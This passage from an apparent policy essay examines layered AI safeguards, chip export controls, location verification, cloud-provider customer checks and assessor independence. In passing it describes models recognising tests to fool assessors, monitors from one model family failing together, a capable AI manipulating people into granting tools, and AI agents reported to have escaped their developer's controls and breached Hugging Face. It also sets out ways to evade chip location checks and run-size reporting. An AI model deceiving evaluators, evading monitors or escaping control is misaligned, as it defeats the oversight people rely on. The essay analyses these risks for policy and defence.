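- Data from the developer. An outside assessor, a government office and a cloud provider may all rely on the same test results.
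- The same test suite. A model that recognizes the tests can fool every assessor who runs them.
- The same funder. Several assessors may depend on one company for money or access, which gives all of them the same reason to soften their findings.
- The same AI model as monitor. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that an input which fools a model will also fool a monitor from the same model family. Filters can share a language gap too. If one cannot read Telugu written in Latin letters, the next probably can't either.

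Suppose three assessors each miss a dangerous ability 10% of the time, and 80% of those misses come from data the developer gave all three. The chance that all three miss it is about 8%, so three favorable reports would give little more assurance than one.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure.

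His first reason was that a new component can disable the others. Sagan used the example of aircraft engines and assumed that 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy all the other engines. A 10% chance of failure per engine is unrealistically high but makes the effect easy to see. At that rate, a plane with one engine would crash 10% of the time. A second engine would lower this to 8.2%, but a third would raise it to 11.5%, because each added engine is another that can destroy the rest. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

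This is worse than anything in the beta-factor model, where an extra layer is sometimes useless but never harmful. The closest AI equivalent is access to a model's weights, because every assessor or hosting provider that holds a copy is another place to steal them from. Guards can also steal what they protect, and *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

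Sagan's second reason was shirking. Unlike engines, people can be aware of one another, and those who know that others are checking may check less carefully themselves. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman suspected shirking in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and apparently none of them noticed that some switches were upside down.

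Shirking can greatly reduce the protection that several layers give. If it raises the share of attacks that each of three independent layers misses from 10% to 30%, the share that gets past all three rises from 0.1% to 2.7%, a 27-fold increase. That is still better than a single layer that misses 10%. Each of the three would have to miss about 46% before together they were no better than that single layer.

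The third reason was overconfidence. In 1986, managers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets wanted to postpone its launch because the cold could stiffen the rubber ring sealing a joint. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring, but the cold stiffened both. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing a model early because a hosting provider will be monitoring the model's users.

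Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects were possible but noted that there was no public data on their size. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. The team's effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each additional guard reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value. The team's effectiveness then peaked at about 92% with five guards and declined slowly after that.

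Bunn also gave reasons why having more guards might help. Guards may run away if they expect to lose, so having enough colleagues may persuade them to stay and fight. A larger team can also require two people to be present for any critical task, so that a traitor cannot act alone. An AI company could apply the same rule to anyone who wants to copy a model's weights or turn off a monitor.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force. When some guards were infiltrators, security got worse as the force grew, and shirking added to the damage. Overconfidence left the system with less room for error but did not backfire by itself. In an earlier version of the paper, security reached its target when managers expanded their capacity to supervise guards as they hired more.

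However, a simulation mostly reflects its assumptions. In a 2017 talk transcribed by CISAC (2017), Stanford's international security center, Sagan described his exchange with Bunn as fairly theoretical. He said they had realized that good empirical work on insider threats was missing.

Sagan's argument is a good reason to be selective about adding layers, but not to go back to a single layer. A new party should have its own task, so that it cannot assume someone else is doing it. It should have only the access that task requires. Other parties should never treat its presence as a reason to do less.

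### AI systems that could defeat every layer

A more radical objection is that a sufficiently capable AI system would get past any combination of safeguards people could build. In the beta-factor model, this means p and b are both close to 1. The shared cause of failure is the system's own ability, so adding layers would barely help.

Dung and Mai argue that human feedback stops working when people can no longer tell whether an answer is true. Debate between AI systems should keep working for longer, but at some point the judge would not be able to follow the arguments, much as a gorilla could not judge a debate between humans. They also suggest that a superintelligent chatbot might manipulate people into giving it tools it was not supposed to have.

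I think the objection is right about a system far more capable than its overseers, but current systems are not at that level. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped OpenAI's controls, but Hugging Face detected and contained them. Some safeguards also don't depend on outthinking the attacker. For example, no program on a hospital's network can reach an offline backup unless someone connects it, though a system that is good enough at persuasion might get someone to do that.

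Layers can also reveal problems while there is still time to stop. If monitors catch a model evading its controls during training, the developer can halt before building a more capable one. This only works if the developer does halt, and the product rule doesn't account for whether it will. Dung and Mai argue that developers should be more cautious if their safety techniques turn out to fail together.

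The objection also shows that failure rates do not stay fixed. Bunn makes a similar point about guards, who may reliably defeat three attackers and lose badly to ten. Nuclear regulators therefore specify the number and abilities of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, then test the site with mock attackers. Anyone giving a failure rate for an AI safeguard needs to specify the attackers in the same way. A filter that stops 90% of attacks by one model may stop far fewer by its successor, so testers have to measure the filter's failure rate again.

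## What chipmakers can check and enforce

Chipmakers can act before a dangerous model exists, and only a few companies design or manufacture the chips needed to train one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimates that high-end data center chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules about them need not affect most of the electronics industry. Chips are also physical objects that an inspector can count, whereas anyone can copy data or software.

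Chipmakers' current duties come mostly from export controls, which are government rules on what companies may sell abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These restrictions are meant to keep computing power from a rival state rather than to make AI models safe, but a government could use the same checks to learn who is able to train a very capable model. It could go further and require chipmakers to track resale, confirm where chips are, build chips that produce verifiable records of what they have run, or make chips stop working without a current license.

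### Checking buyers and resellers

The least intrusive duty is a know-your-customer check. The seller finds out who owns the buyer, whether the order makes sense for a company of that size, and whether the buyer is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a license to buy controlled American goods. The check takes staff time and loses the seller some sales, but it stops a listed company from buying in its own name.

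Buyers usually evade restrictions by purchasing chips in someone else's name. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies.

Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers, tested this kind of check. Megaspeed bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and US investigators suspect that some went on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and nobody has proved the allegation in court. The investigation began in 2024, according to Raj's *Explained*. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision.

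*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and really tried to prevent leakage, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia has since formed a committee to oversee its export compliance.

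Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed long before the government listed the company, but it did so only after investigators had asked for its records. A private no-sell list also does not bind other sellers of Nvidia chips. And a seller has the same incentive problem as a developer, since it earns money from the orders it ought to refuse.

The government's check did no better. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Democrats in Congress are now investigating how much influence Nvidia had over the inquiry. If Nvidia had much influence, its own check and the government's shared a cause of failure.

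Even the effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that it does almost nothing, because Commerce left out a designation that extends such listings to goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that Commerce will now deny Megaspeed licenses by default. Since November 19, most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have also needed a license for high-end AI chips, with an exemption for US-based companies. A country-wide rule is harder to evade by founding a new company, but it also burdens honest buyers.

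### Tracking resale

Customer checks end at the first sale. To follow a chip further, a government can keep a register of serial numbers and require each owner to report when a chip changes hands. If a chip then turns up in the wrong country, investigators know who had it last.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could create such a register. Its House sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, proposed a version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad. The department could also demand information from anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards a covered chip.

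The official estimate of the bill's cost is low. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects Commerce to need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. CBO puts the cost to companies of supplying information below $214 million a year, the threshold above which it must flag a burden on business. But that figure excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because CBO does not count conditions on an export license as a mandate.

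Owners can register false information about their chips, so somebody has to inspect. Inspectors do not have to find every chip. If 5% of the chips at a large data center are missing, a random check of 100 serial numbers has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^100). If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 63%. Visits are expensive, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers video walkthroughs as a cheaper substitute but warns that an operator could stage them or use AI to fake the video.

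### Verifying a chip's location

A server can check a chip remotely because many modern AI chips sign messages with a secret key, which lets the server confirm which chip has answered. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Each message should contain a new random number so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

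The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. If the round trip takes t seconds and the signal travels at speed v, the chip is at most v × t / 2 away. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km. In a vacuum, light travels at about 300,000 km per second, which gives a limit of 1,500 km. The larger figure is safer because a smuggler might send the signal by radio, which is almost that fast.

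Suppose an owner has registered a chip at a data center in Singapore, near a landmark server, but has moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. The chip's reply will reach the server at least 25 milliseconds after the server sends its request, even if both signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive any sooner, so a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shanghai. The server's location also matters. Bangkok is only about 800 km from the southern tip of China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there would not prove that the chip was outside China.

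A fast reply clears a chip, but a slow one does not show that anybody moved it, because congestion, an indirect cable route or a busy processor can also delay replies. If 1% of replies from chips that haven't moved are late, a daily check on 100,000 of them produces 1,000 false alarms a day. Using the fastest of three replies would reduce that to one every ten days if the delays were independent, but often they won't be, because one damaged cable can slow down every chip in a building. Operators should therefore spread the repeat checks over time and use several servers. IAPS suggests using the delay check first, then ordering a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong.

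There are four main ways to evade the check:

- Steal the key. A smuggler who extracts a chip's key can load it onto a computer near the server, which then answers in the chip's place.
- Divert the chip before anyone installs it. IAPS notes that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.
- Keep it offline. Some legitimate data centers also have no internet connection, so silence is not proof of smuggling.
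- Leave the chip where it is and rent it out. A chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a Chinese company uses it over the internet. Commerce issued an interim rule about this in November 2026, and enforcing it will depend largely on cloud providers' checks of their own customers.

Stealing keys is harder at scale. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software-only checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that smuggling a whole data center would mean faking the location of many thousands of chips. Engineers interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also suggest having neighboring machines confirm one another's presence. A smuggler would then have to move the entire group.

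The checks themselves look cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Following up false alarms would cost more. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses a similar system to guard its AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

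### How many chips smugglers divert

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally, and most of the public evidence comes from individual cases. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, each billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips, more than the 20,000 in the earlier example of a training run.

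Such cases, if proven, establish only a minimum amount of smuggling, since they leave out every smuggler who wasn't caught. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has called the diversion found so far insignificant and a drop in the ocean beside the computing capacity China already has. But that compares detected smuggling with a whole country's capacity, and a single developer might need only a small fraction of that capacity to train a dangerous model.

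A random sample of exported chips would give a better estimate of smuggling. If inspectors looked for 1,000 chips and could not find 30, the missing share would be about 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Some of the missing chips would be broken or lost, so this would be an upper estimate of smuggling among the chips sampled. Inspectors would need a complete register to draw the sample from, which is another reason to track resale.

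### Attesting what a chip has run

A chip's location does not reveal what it is computing. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that could measure their own work, such as the number of operations performed, and sign the record. An inspector could add up the records from every chip in a data center and compare the total with what the developer declared. In principle, this would reveal the size of a training run without exposing the model or its data.

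They also propose checking how many chips have high-speed connections to one another, because training a frontier model requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Encrypted connections could confirm the size of a cluster or, if the law required it, limit it. Either method could expose a large undeclared training run. A developer might try to evade them by tampering with the chips, leaving some out of the records, or dividing a run among several smaller clusters.

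These methods are much less mature than location checks. O'Gara and colleagues list cost, effects on operations and development time as open questions. The chips would also have to withstand attackers with physical access to them, possibly including governments.

### Requiring a license to run

The most intrusive duty would be to build chips that perform operations only if they hold a valid license, which they check cryptographically. O'Gara and colleagues call this offline licensing. If licenses expire, the authority can disable a diverted chip without finding it, by declining to renew its license. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, plans to propose licensing for advanced processors in 2027.

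A smuggler could try to physically disable the check, forge licenses with a stolen signing key, or collect long-lasting licenses before moving the chips. Honest users would also be at risk, because data centers around the world could lose their computing power at the same time if attackers took over the licensing authority or it stopped working. Like the third engine in Sagan's airplane, licensing would be a safeguard that adds a new way for everything else to fail.

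### Where the law stands

Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking, but not licensing. *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Representative Huizenga's office, describes a bill that would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*.

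Huizenga's June 2026 text is milder than the original. It gives Commerce a year to write the rules and lets it choose among location checks by server, on-site audits, and attestations from companies it trusts. It does not require physical changes to hardware or apply to chips inside the United States. After giving Congress 30 days' notice, Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. Much would therefore depend on Commerce, which took 17 months longer than Nvidia to act on Megaspeed.

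The main difference between the House and Senate versions of the defense bill seems to have been that only the Senate's included chip measures. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate version contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China, and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. The House passed its version in July. In November, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, was still calling for the final bill to include the Senate's chip provisions, which suggests that the House version lacked them.

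By December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to put all three in the final bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that the last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on December 3. The leaders had not yet released the text, and the bill still had to pass. As Eastland describes it, the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had described a draft with a permanent ban.

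### Objections to built-in controls

Nvidia's position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and the fear is that hackers or foreign spies would find any built for the US government. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip. The chip was a 1990s encryption device to which the US government would have held spare keys, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

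Huizenga's bill specifies only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, and it leaves the department's other powers intact. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, therefore overstates the case when it replies that the bill explicitly forbids them. The comparison with Clipper is also weak, at least for location checks. Clipper would have let officials read private messages, whereas a signed reply to a server reveals which chip sent it and roughly where that chip is.

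The objection is stronger against licensing, which is a kill switch by design, and against attestation. In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade group ITI criticizes an earlier version of the bill that raised the possibility of "workload verification methods." ITI argues that even suggesting Washington might receive reports on what customers run would make foreign buyers trust American chips less. Huizenga's June text doesn't name workload checks among its options.

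Critics also doubt that the technology works. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia did not confirm this. But on November 30, it announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though Nvidia still has to show that the software works when a chip's owner tries to trick it.

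Researchers keep finding flaws in the hardware. In *AI's hidden attack surface*, Osborne (2026) describes how a University of Toronto team flipped a single bit in a GPU's memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The attack did not affect the keys that chips use to sign messages, so it doesn't show that location checks would fail. But it is a reason to have outsiders try to break any built-in control before a law depends on it.

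### What chips cannot show

An inspector who knows where every chip is and how much computation it has done still can't tell from this how the resulting model behaves. Two training runs of the same size can produce one model that refuses to attack a hospital and another that agrees to do it. Checks on buyers or chip locations would not have flagged the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the attack did not require an unauthorized party to have the chips.

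Chip controls are also weak against models that need little computing power. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines more than 5,000 open models and finds that the model size needed for a competitive test score fell more than tenfold in a year. It also estimates the computing power needed to repeat past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with small models. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, an old type that export controls don't cover, would be enough for any of these campaigns. A buyer could get ten on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

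Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that such small models can carry out these campaigns. The campaigns are also less severe than a biological attack, and the models that could help with such an attack may stay large for longer. If they do, chip controls can still delay attackers who would have to train or run a model themselves.

Lowering the threshold to cover small models would not solve the problem, because a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also block ordinary work. Puri also measured speech transcription, spam detection and predicting the shapes of proteins, and each task needed more computing power than any of the campaigns.

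## What cloud and hosting providers can check and enforce

A cloud provider deals with its customer for as long as the rental lasts, while a chipmaker may lose track of a chip after selling it. The provider knows who pays the bill and how many chips the customer is using, and it can cut off service at any time. It can also act against a single customer, whereas an export ban on chips may affect every buyer in a country.

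Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that governments use cloud providers much as they already use airlines, which have to check passengers' identities, keep records and deny boarding in some cases. They described four roles for cloud providers and judged how feasible each was at the time:

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
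| Securer | Protect models and data from theft and sabotage | Likely good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against persistent experts with plenty of money |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used how much computing power | High, since providers already collect much of this for billing |
| Verifier | Check who customers are and whether they use the chips as they claim | Likely for identity, amount of computation and spotting large training runs; impossible for details such as the training data, unless the provider reads the customer's code or data |
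| Enforcer | Limit or end service to customers who break the rules | High for a whole account; impossible for one particular model, unless the provider reads the customer's code or data |

Cloud providers share responsibility for security with their customers. The provider guards the building, updates the hardware and keeps customers' work separate, while the developer decides which of its staff can access a model's weights. Physical security at the data center does not help if one of the developer's employees gives away a password.

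*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a finished model, and found that fifteen had a technical basis in commercial products. But these can be considered ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

### Checking a customer

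Suppose a new company asks a cloud provider for 5,000 chips for 145 days. A thorough know-your-customer procedure would have six steps.

1. Identity. The provider checks the company's registration, confirms who is signing the contract, and looks for both on sanctions lists and the Entity List.
2. Beneficial owner. It finds out who ultimately owns or controls the company, which may be someone who could not rent the chips openly.
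3. Purpose. The customer states whether it will train a model, run one for users, or do something else, such as forecast the weather.
4. Size of the job. The provider estimates how many operations the chips could perform and adds any other rentals by the same owner. If the total could cross a legal threshold, the provider asks for proof that the customer has notified the government.
5. Report. The provider tells the government about any rental that the law singles out, such as a very large training run. It keeps its other records in case investigators need them later.
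6. Refusal. If the answers do not add up, the provider turns the customer down. For an existing customer, it can reduce the number of chips while it investigates, or close the account.

The provider has to repeat the checks on purpose and size during the rental, because a customer who said it would forecast the weather can start training an AI model the next day. Ownership is probably the hardest thing to check, since a cloud provider has no police powers to trace it through a chain of foreign companies. The provider also has a financial reason not to investigate too closely, since refusing this customer would cost it about $35 million in revenue at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

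### What US law requires

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making part of this procedure compulsory. Cloud providers would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers who rent computing power on the largest scale, because domestic developers can also produce dangerous models.

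Commerce proposed the rule to help carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finished the rule.

Congress has concentrated on a different problem, that Chinese companies can rent chips they are barred from buying. US export controls have generally not applied to remote use when the chips stay in a permitted country, as Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the test is whether use of the item could seriously endanger US national security or foreign policy.

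The bill leaves Commerce to decide which countries, chips and customers to cover. The Senate version may define cloud infrastructure services too narrowly, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends widening the definition.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not voted on it by the end of July. Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defense bill. As of December 4, however, it was not among the three chip measures that congressional leaders had agreed to include in that bill. Commerce's interim rule of November 2026 addresses the same practice, but a rule is easier for a later administration to withdraw than a law is to repeal.

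Even if the bill passes, it will not create a general check on who trains dangerous models, because it applies only to foreign customers.

### Splitting a run across four providers

O'Gara and colleagues note that Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order is no longer in force, but its threshold shows why checks by separate companies can fail.

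If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or about 145 days on 20,000 chips.

The customer who asked for 5,000 chips for 145 days would therefore perform a quarter of such a run, or 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If it rented the same amount from three other providers, the four rentals together would reach the threshold, but each provider could follow the procedure perfectly and find nothing to report.

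Training one model at four sites at once is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly. But the developer could use the providers in turn, renting 20,000 chips from one for 36 days, saving the partly trained model, and continuing with the next. Each provider would again see only a quarter of the run.

Heim and colleagues recommend standardizing and combining providers' reports to prevent this. For each large rental, a provider could send a government office four facts:

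- the customer's beneficial owner
- the type of chip and the number of chip-hours
- the dates of the rental
- whether the work looked like training.

The office would then add up the rentals by owner. For this to work, providers would have to report customers whose use is well below the threshold. If they reported every customer who used more than 10^25 operations, the office would see all four rentals in the example, and a developer would need at least ten providers to reach the threshold without being reported.

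The total would still be wrong if the developer rented through four front companies and nobody found the common owner. It would also omit computing power rented from providers in countries that did not take part, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. They would also count computing power in companies' own data centers, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by using its own hardware instead of renting.

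### What power, network and billing data reveal

Billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the number of operations. Suppose a chip can perform up to 10^15 operations per second but sustains 40% of that in practice. A customer who rents 20,000 of them for 58 days could have performed 10^26 operations at most, but probably performed about 4 × 10^25. Billing data can therefore show that a small customer stayed below the threshold, but it can't prove that a large one crossed it.

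Cloud providers can use power and network data to help work out what kind of work their chips are doing. A large pre-training run usually keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them and little to the internet. When a company runs a finished model for the public, activity rises and falls with demand, and requests and answers travel over the internet. The provider can measure all this without reading the customer's files. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably identify both kinds of work from data they mostly already have.

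That is a judgment about feasibility, not a measured success rate. Heim and colleagues also say that these methods need to become harder to evade. A customer could run pointless calculations to disguise the pattern but would have to pay for the extra chip time. Reinforcement learning is another difficulty, because a model trained this way spends much of its time generating answers, as it would if it were serving users.

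Even an accurate method would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, five of whom are training frontier models. A method that is right 95% of the time would probably flag all five, along with about 50 others. That many false alarms would be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call, but a flag would be a poor reason to shut down a customer's work automatically.

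None of this data shows what a model was trained on, whether the developer ran a promised evaluation, or whether the model is dangerous. Confidential computing, which protects data inside the hardware even while the chips process it, might eventually let a customer prove some of these facts without revealing anything else.

### Duties for hosting providers

Heim and colleagues' proposal is about renting raw computing power, so it leaves out services that offer ready-made models. A hosting provider can see much more than a cloud provider, including what users ask and what the model answers.

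In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint published on October 21, 2026, OpenAI distinguishes "inference providers," which host and run models, from "deployers," which offer models or applications to end users. It asks governments to require both groups, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control.

The distinction matters when several companies divide the work. Suppose one company publishes an open-weight model, another hosts it, and a third builds it into a coding assistant. If a user asks the assistant for help breaking into a hospital, the assistant's maker knows whose account it is and the host can see the request, but the model's developer sees nothing. A law that applied only to the model's developer would do nothing about this request.

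The host's duty could include filtering requests and answers, watching for accounts that keep trying after refusals, and suspending them. It could also include checking the identity of customers who want a model's most dangerous capabilities. All hosts would need similar duties, or a blocked user could move to the least careful one.

The host matters more for open-weight models because anyone can remove their built-in refusals by fine-tuning them (training them further on new examples). Ansari found that this defeats safeguards inside the model, while controls that the platform runs outside it can remain. The host's filter may therefore be the only safeguard left on an altered model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers recent open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities.

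A user can avoid the host by renting chips and running the model himself. Sixteen chips, which can be enough for a large open-weight model, use about 11,500 chip-hours in a month. That is roughly one six-thousandth of the training run in the threshold example, so a check designed for huge rentals would miss it. The cloud provider would not see his requests to the model either. Lowering the threshold enough to catch him would mean investigating many ordinary businesses. Duties on hosts therefore block the easiest way to misuse an open-weight model, but they will not stop someone with the skill to run it himself.

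OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules for hosts, because these rules would raise costs for companies that offer competing open-weight models. That does not make the argument wrong, but governments should consider it when they write the detailed requirements.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* makes the libertarian case against these checks. It compares them with US banking law, which requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By Cato's account, the system cost $59 billion in one year and generated 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority. That is about one investigation for every 100,000 reports, though other agencies may also have used the reports.

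Cato's main example is a developer that has to monitor customers who do cybersecurity work. The developer's records could reveal its customers' product plans and unpatched security flaws, and anyone who stole the records would have a list of targets. Researchers and journalists might also stop asking legitimate questions. Criminals could divide their work among several accounts and providers, or switch to open-weight models.

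This argument has less force against checks on the largest cloud rentals. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, so few customers would come near the threshold. The reports would not contain anyone's code or questions, but they would reveal when a developer was training a large model, which its competitors would want to know. The office that collects the reports should therefore not share one provider's reports with another, and should delete them after a fixed period.

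Hosting providers are a harder case because they handle the content itself. Cato points out that a tester hired by a hospital and a member of a ransomware gang might type the same request. But the host then needs other information to tell them apart, most obviously their identity. Cato accepts identity checks for the small group of partners who get early access to the most capable systems. OpenAI already restricts some of its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders.

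Limiting identity checks to capabilities like these would exempt most users, but it would also limit what the checks can achieve. If open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed model, checking who uses that model mainly delays unchecked access to similar capabilities by those few months.

### Cloud companies with a stake in the models

A cloud provider may have to report or cut off a company that it partly owns. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Amazon and Google also train their own models. A provider in this position has a reason to be lenient with its partners. It could also misuse what it learns about a rival's training runs, or use a safety rule as an excuse to cut the rival off.

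Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, wants to remove this conflict by separating the businesses. Her National AI Charter Act, released on October 1, 2026, is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a system modeled on the oversight of national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller companies would need one from a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years.

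Under the framework, a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It would also ban cross-equity stakes, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals. These rules could greatly affect Amazon, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's district, because it rents out computing power, hosts other companies' models and develops its own Nova models.

Other parts of the framework would give the government direct control. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Executives would have to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.

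The framework does not define "AI company" or explain how separation would apply to particular corporate structures. Those details matter a great deal for a developer with its own data centers. If the developer had to sell them, a separate company would see its training runs for the first time, which would help outsiders check the developer's claims. But the sale would be expensive and disruptive, and could expose the models to theft if managed badly.

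Separation would also leave the simplest conflict of interest in place, because an independent cloud provider would still lose about $35 million in revenue by turning away the customer who asked for 5,000 chips. A less drastic reform would require providers to report their own and their partners' training runs on the same terms as everyone else's, and let an outside body compare the reports with power and billing records. Providers would still be tempted to favor their partners, but favoritism would be easier to detect.

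## How to make an outside assessor independent and informed

An outside assessor has to examine the model and the company that built it, because chip sales and cloud bills do not show how a model behaves. METR did this after the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI decided which dates and subjects METR could cover.

An outside assessor needs enough independence to report bad news and enough information to find it. A developer can undermine this by hiring a lenient assessor or by limiting what the assessor sees. The arrangement therefore has to settle who picks the assessor, who pays it, how long it serves, what it may see, what standard it applies, what it may publish, and who must act on its findings.

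### The Gujarat experiment

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own assessors. This is quick and needs no new law, but an assessor that wants to be chosen again has a reason to go easy on the company.

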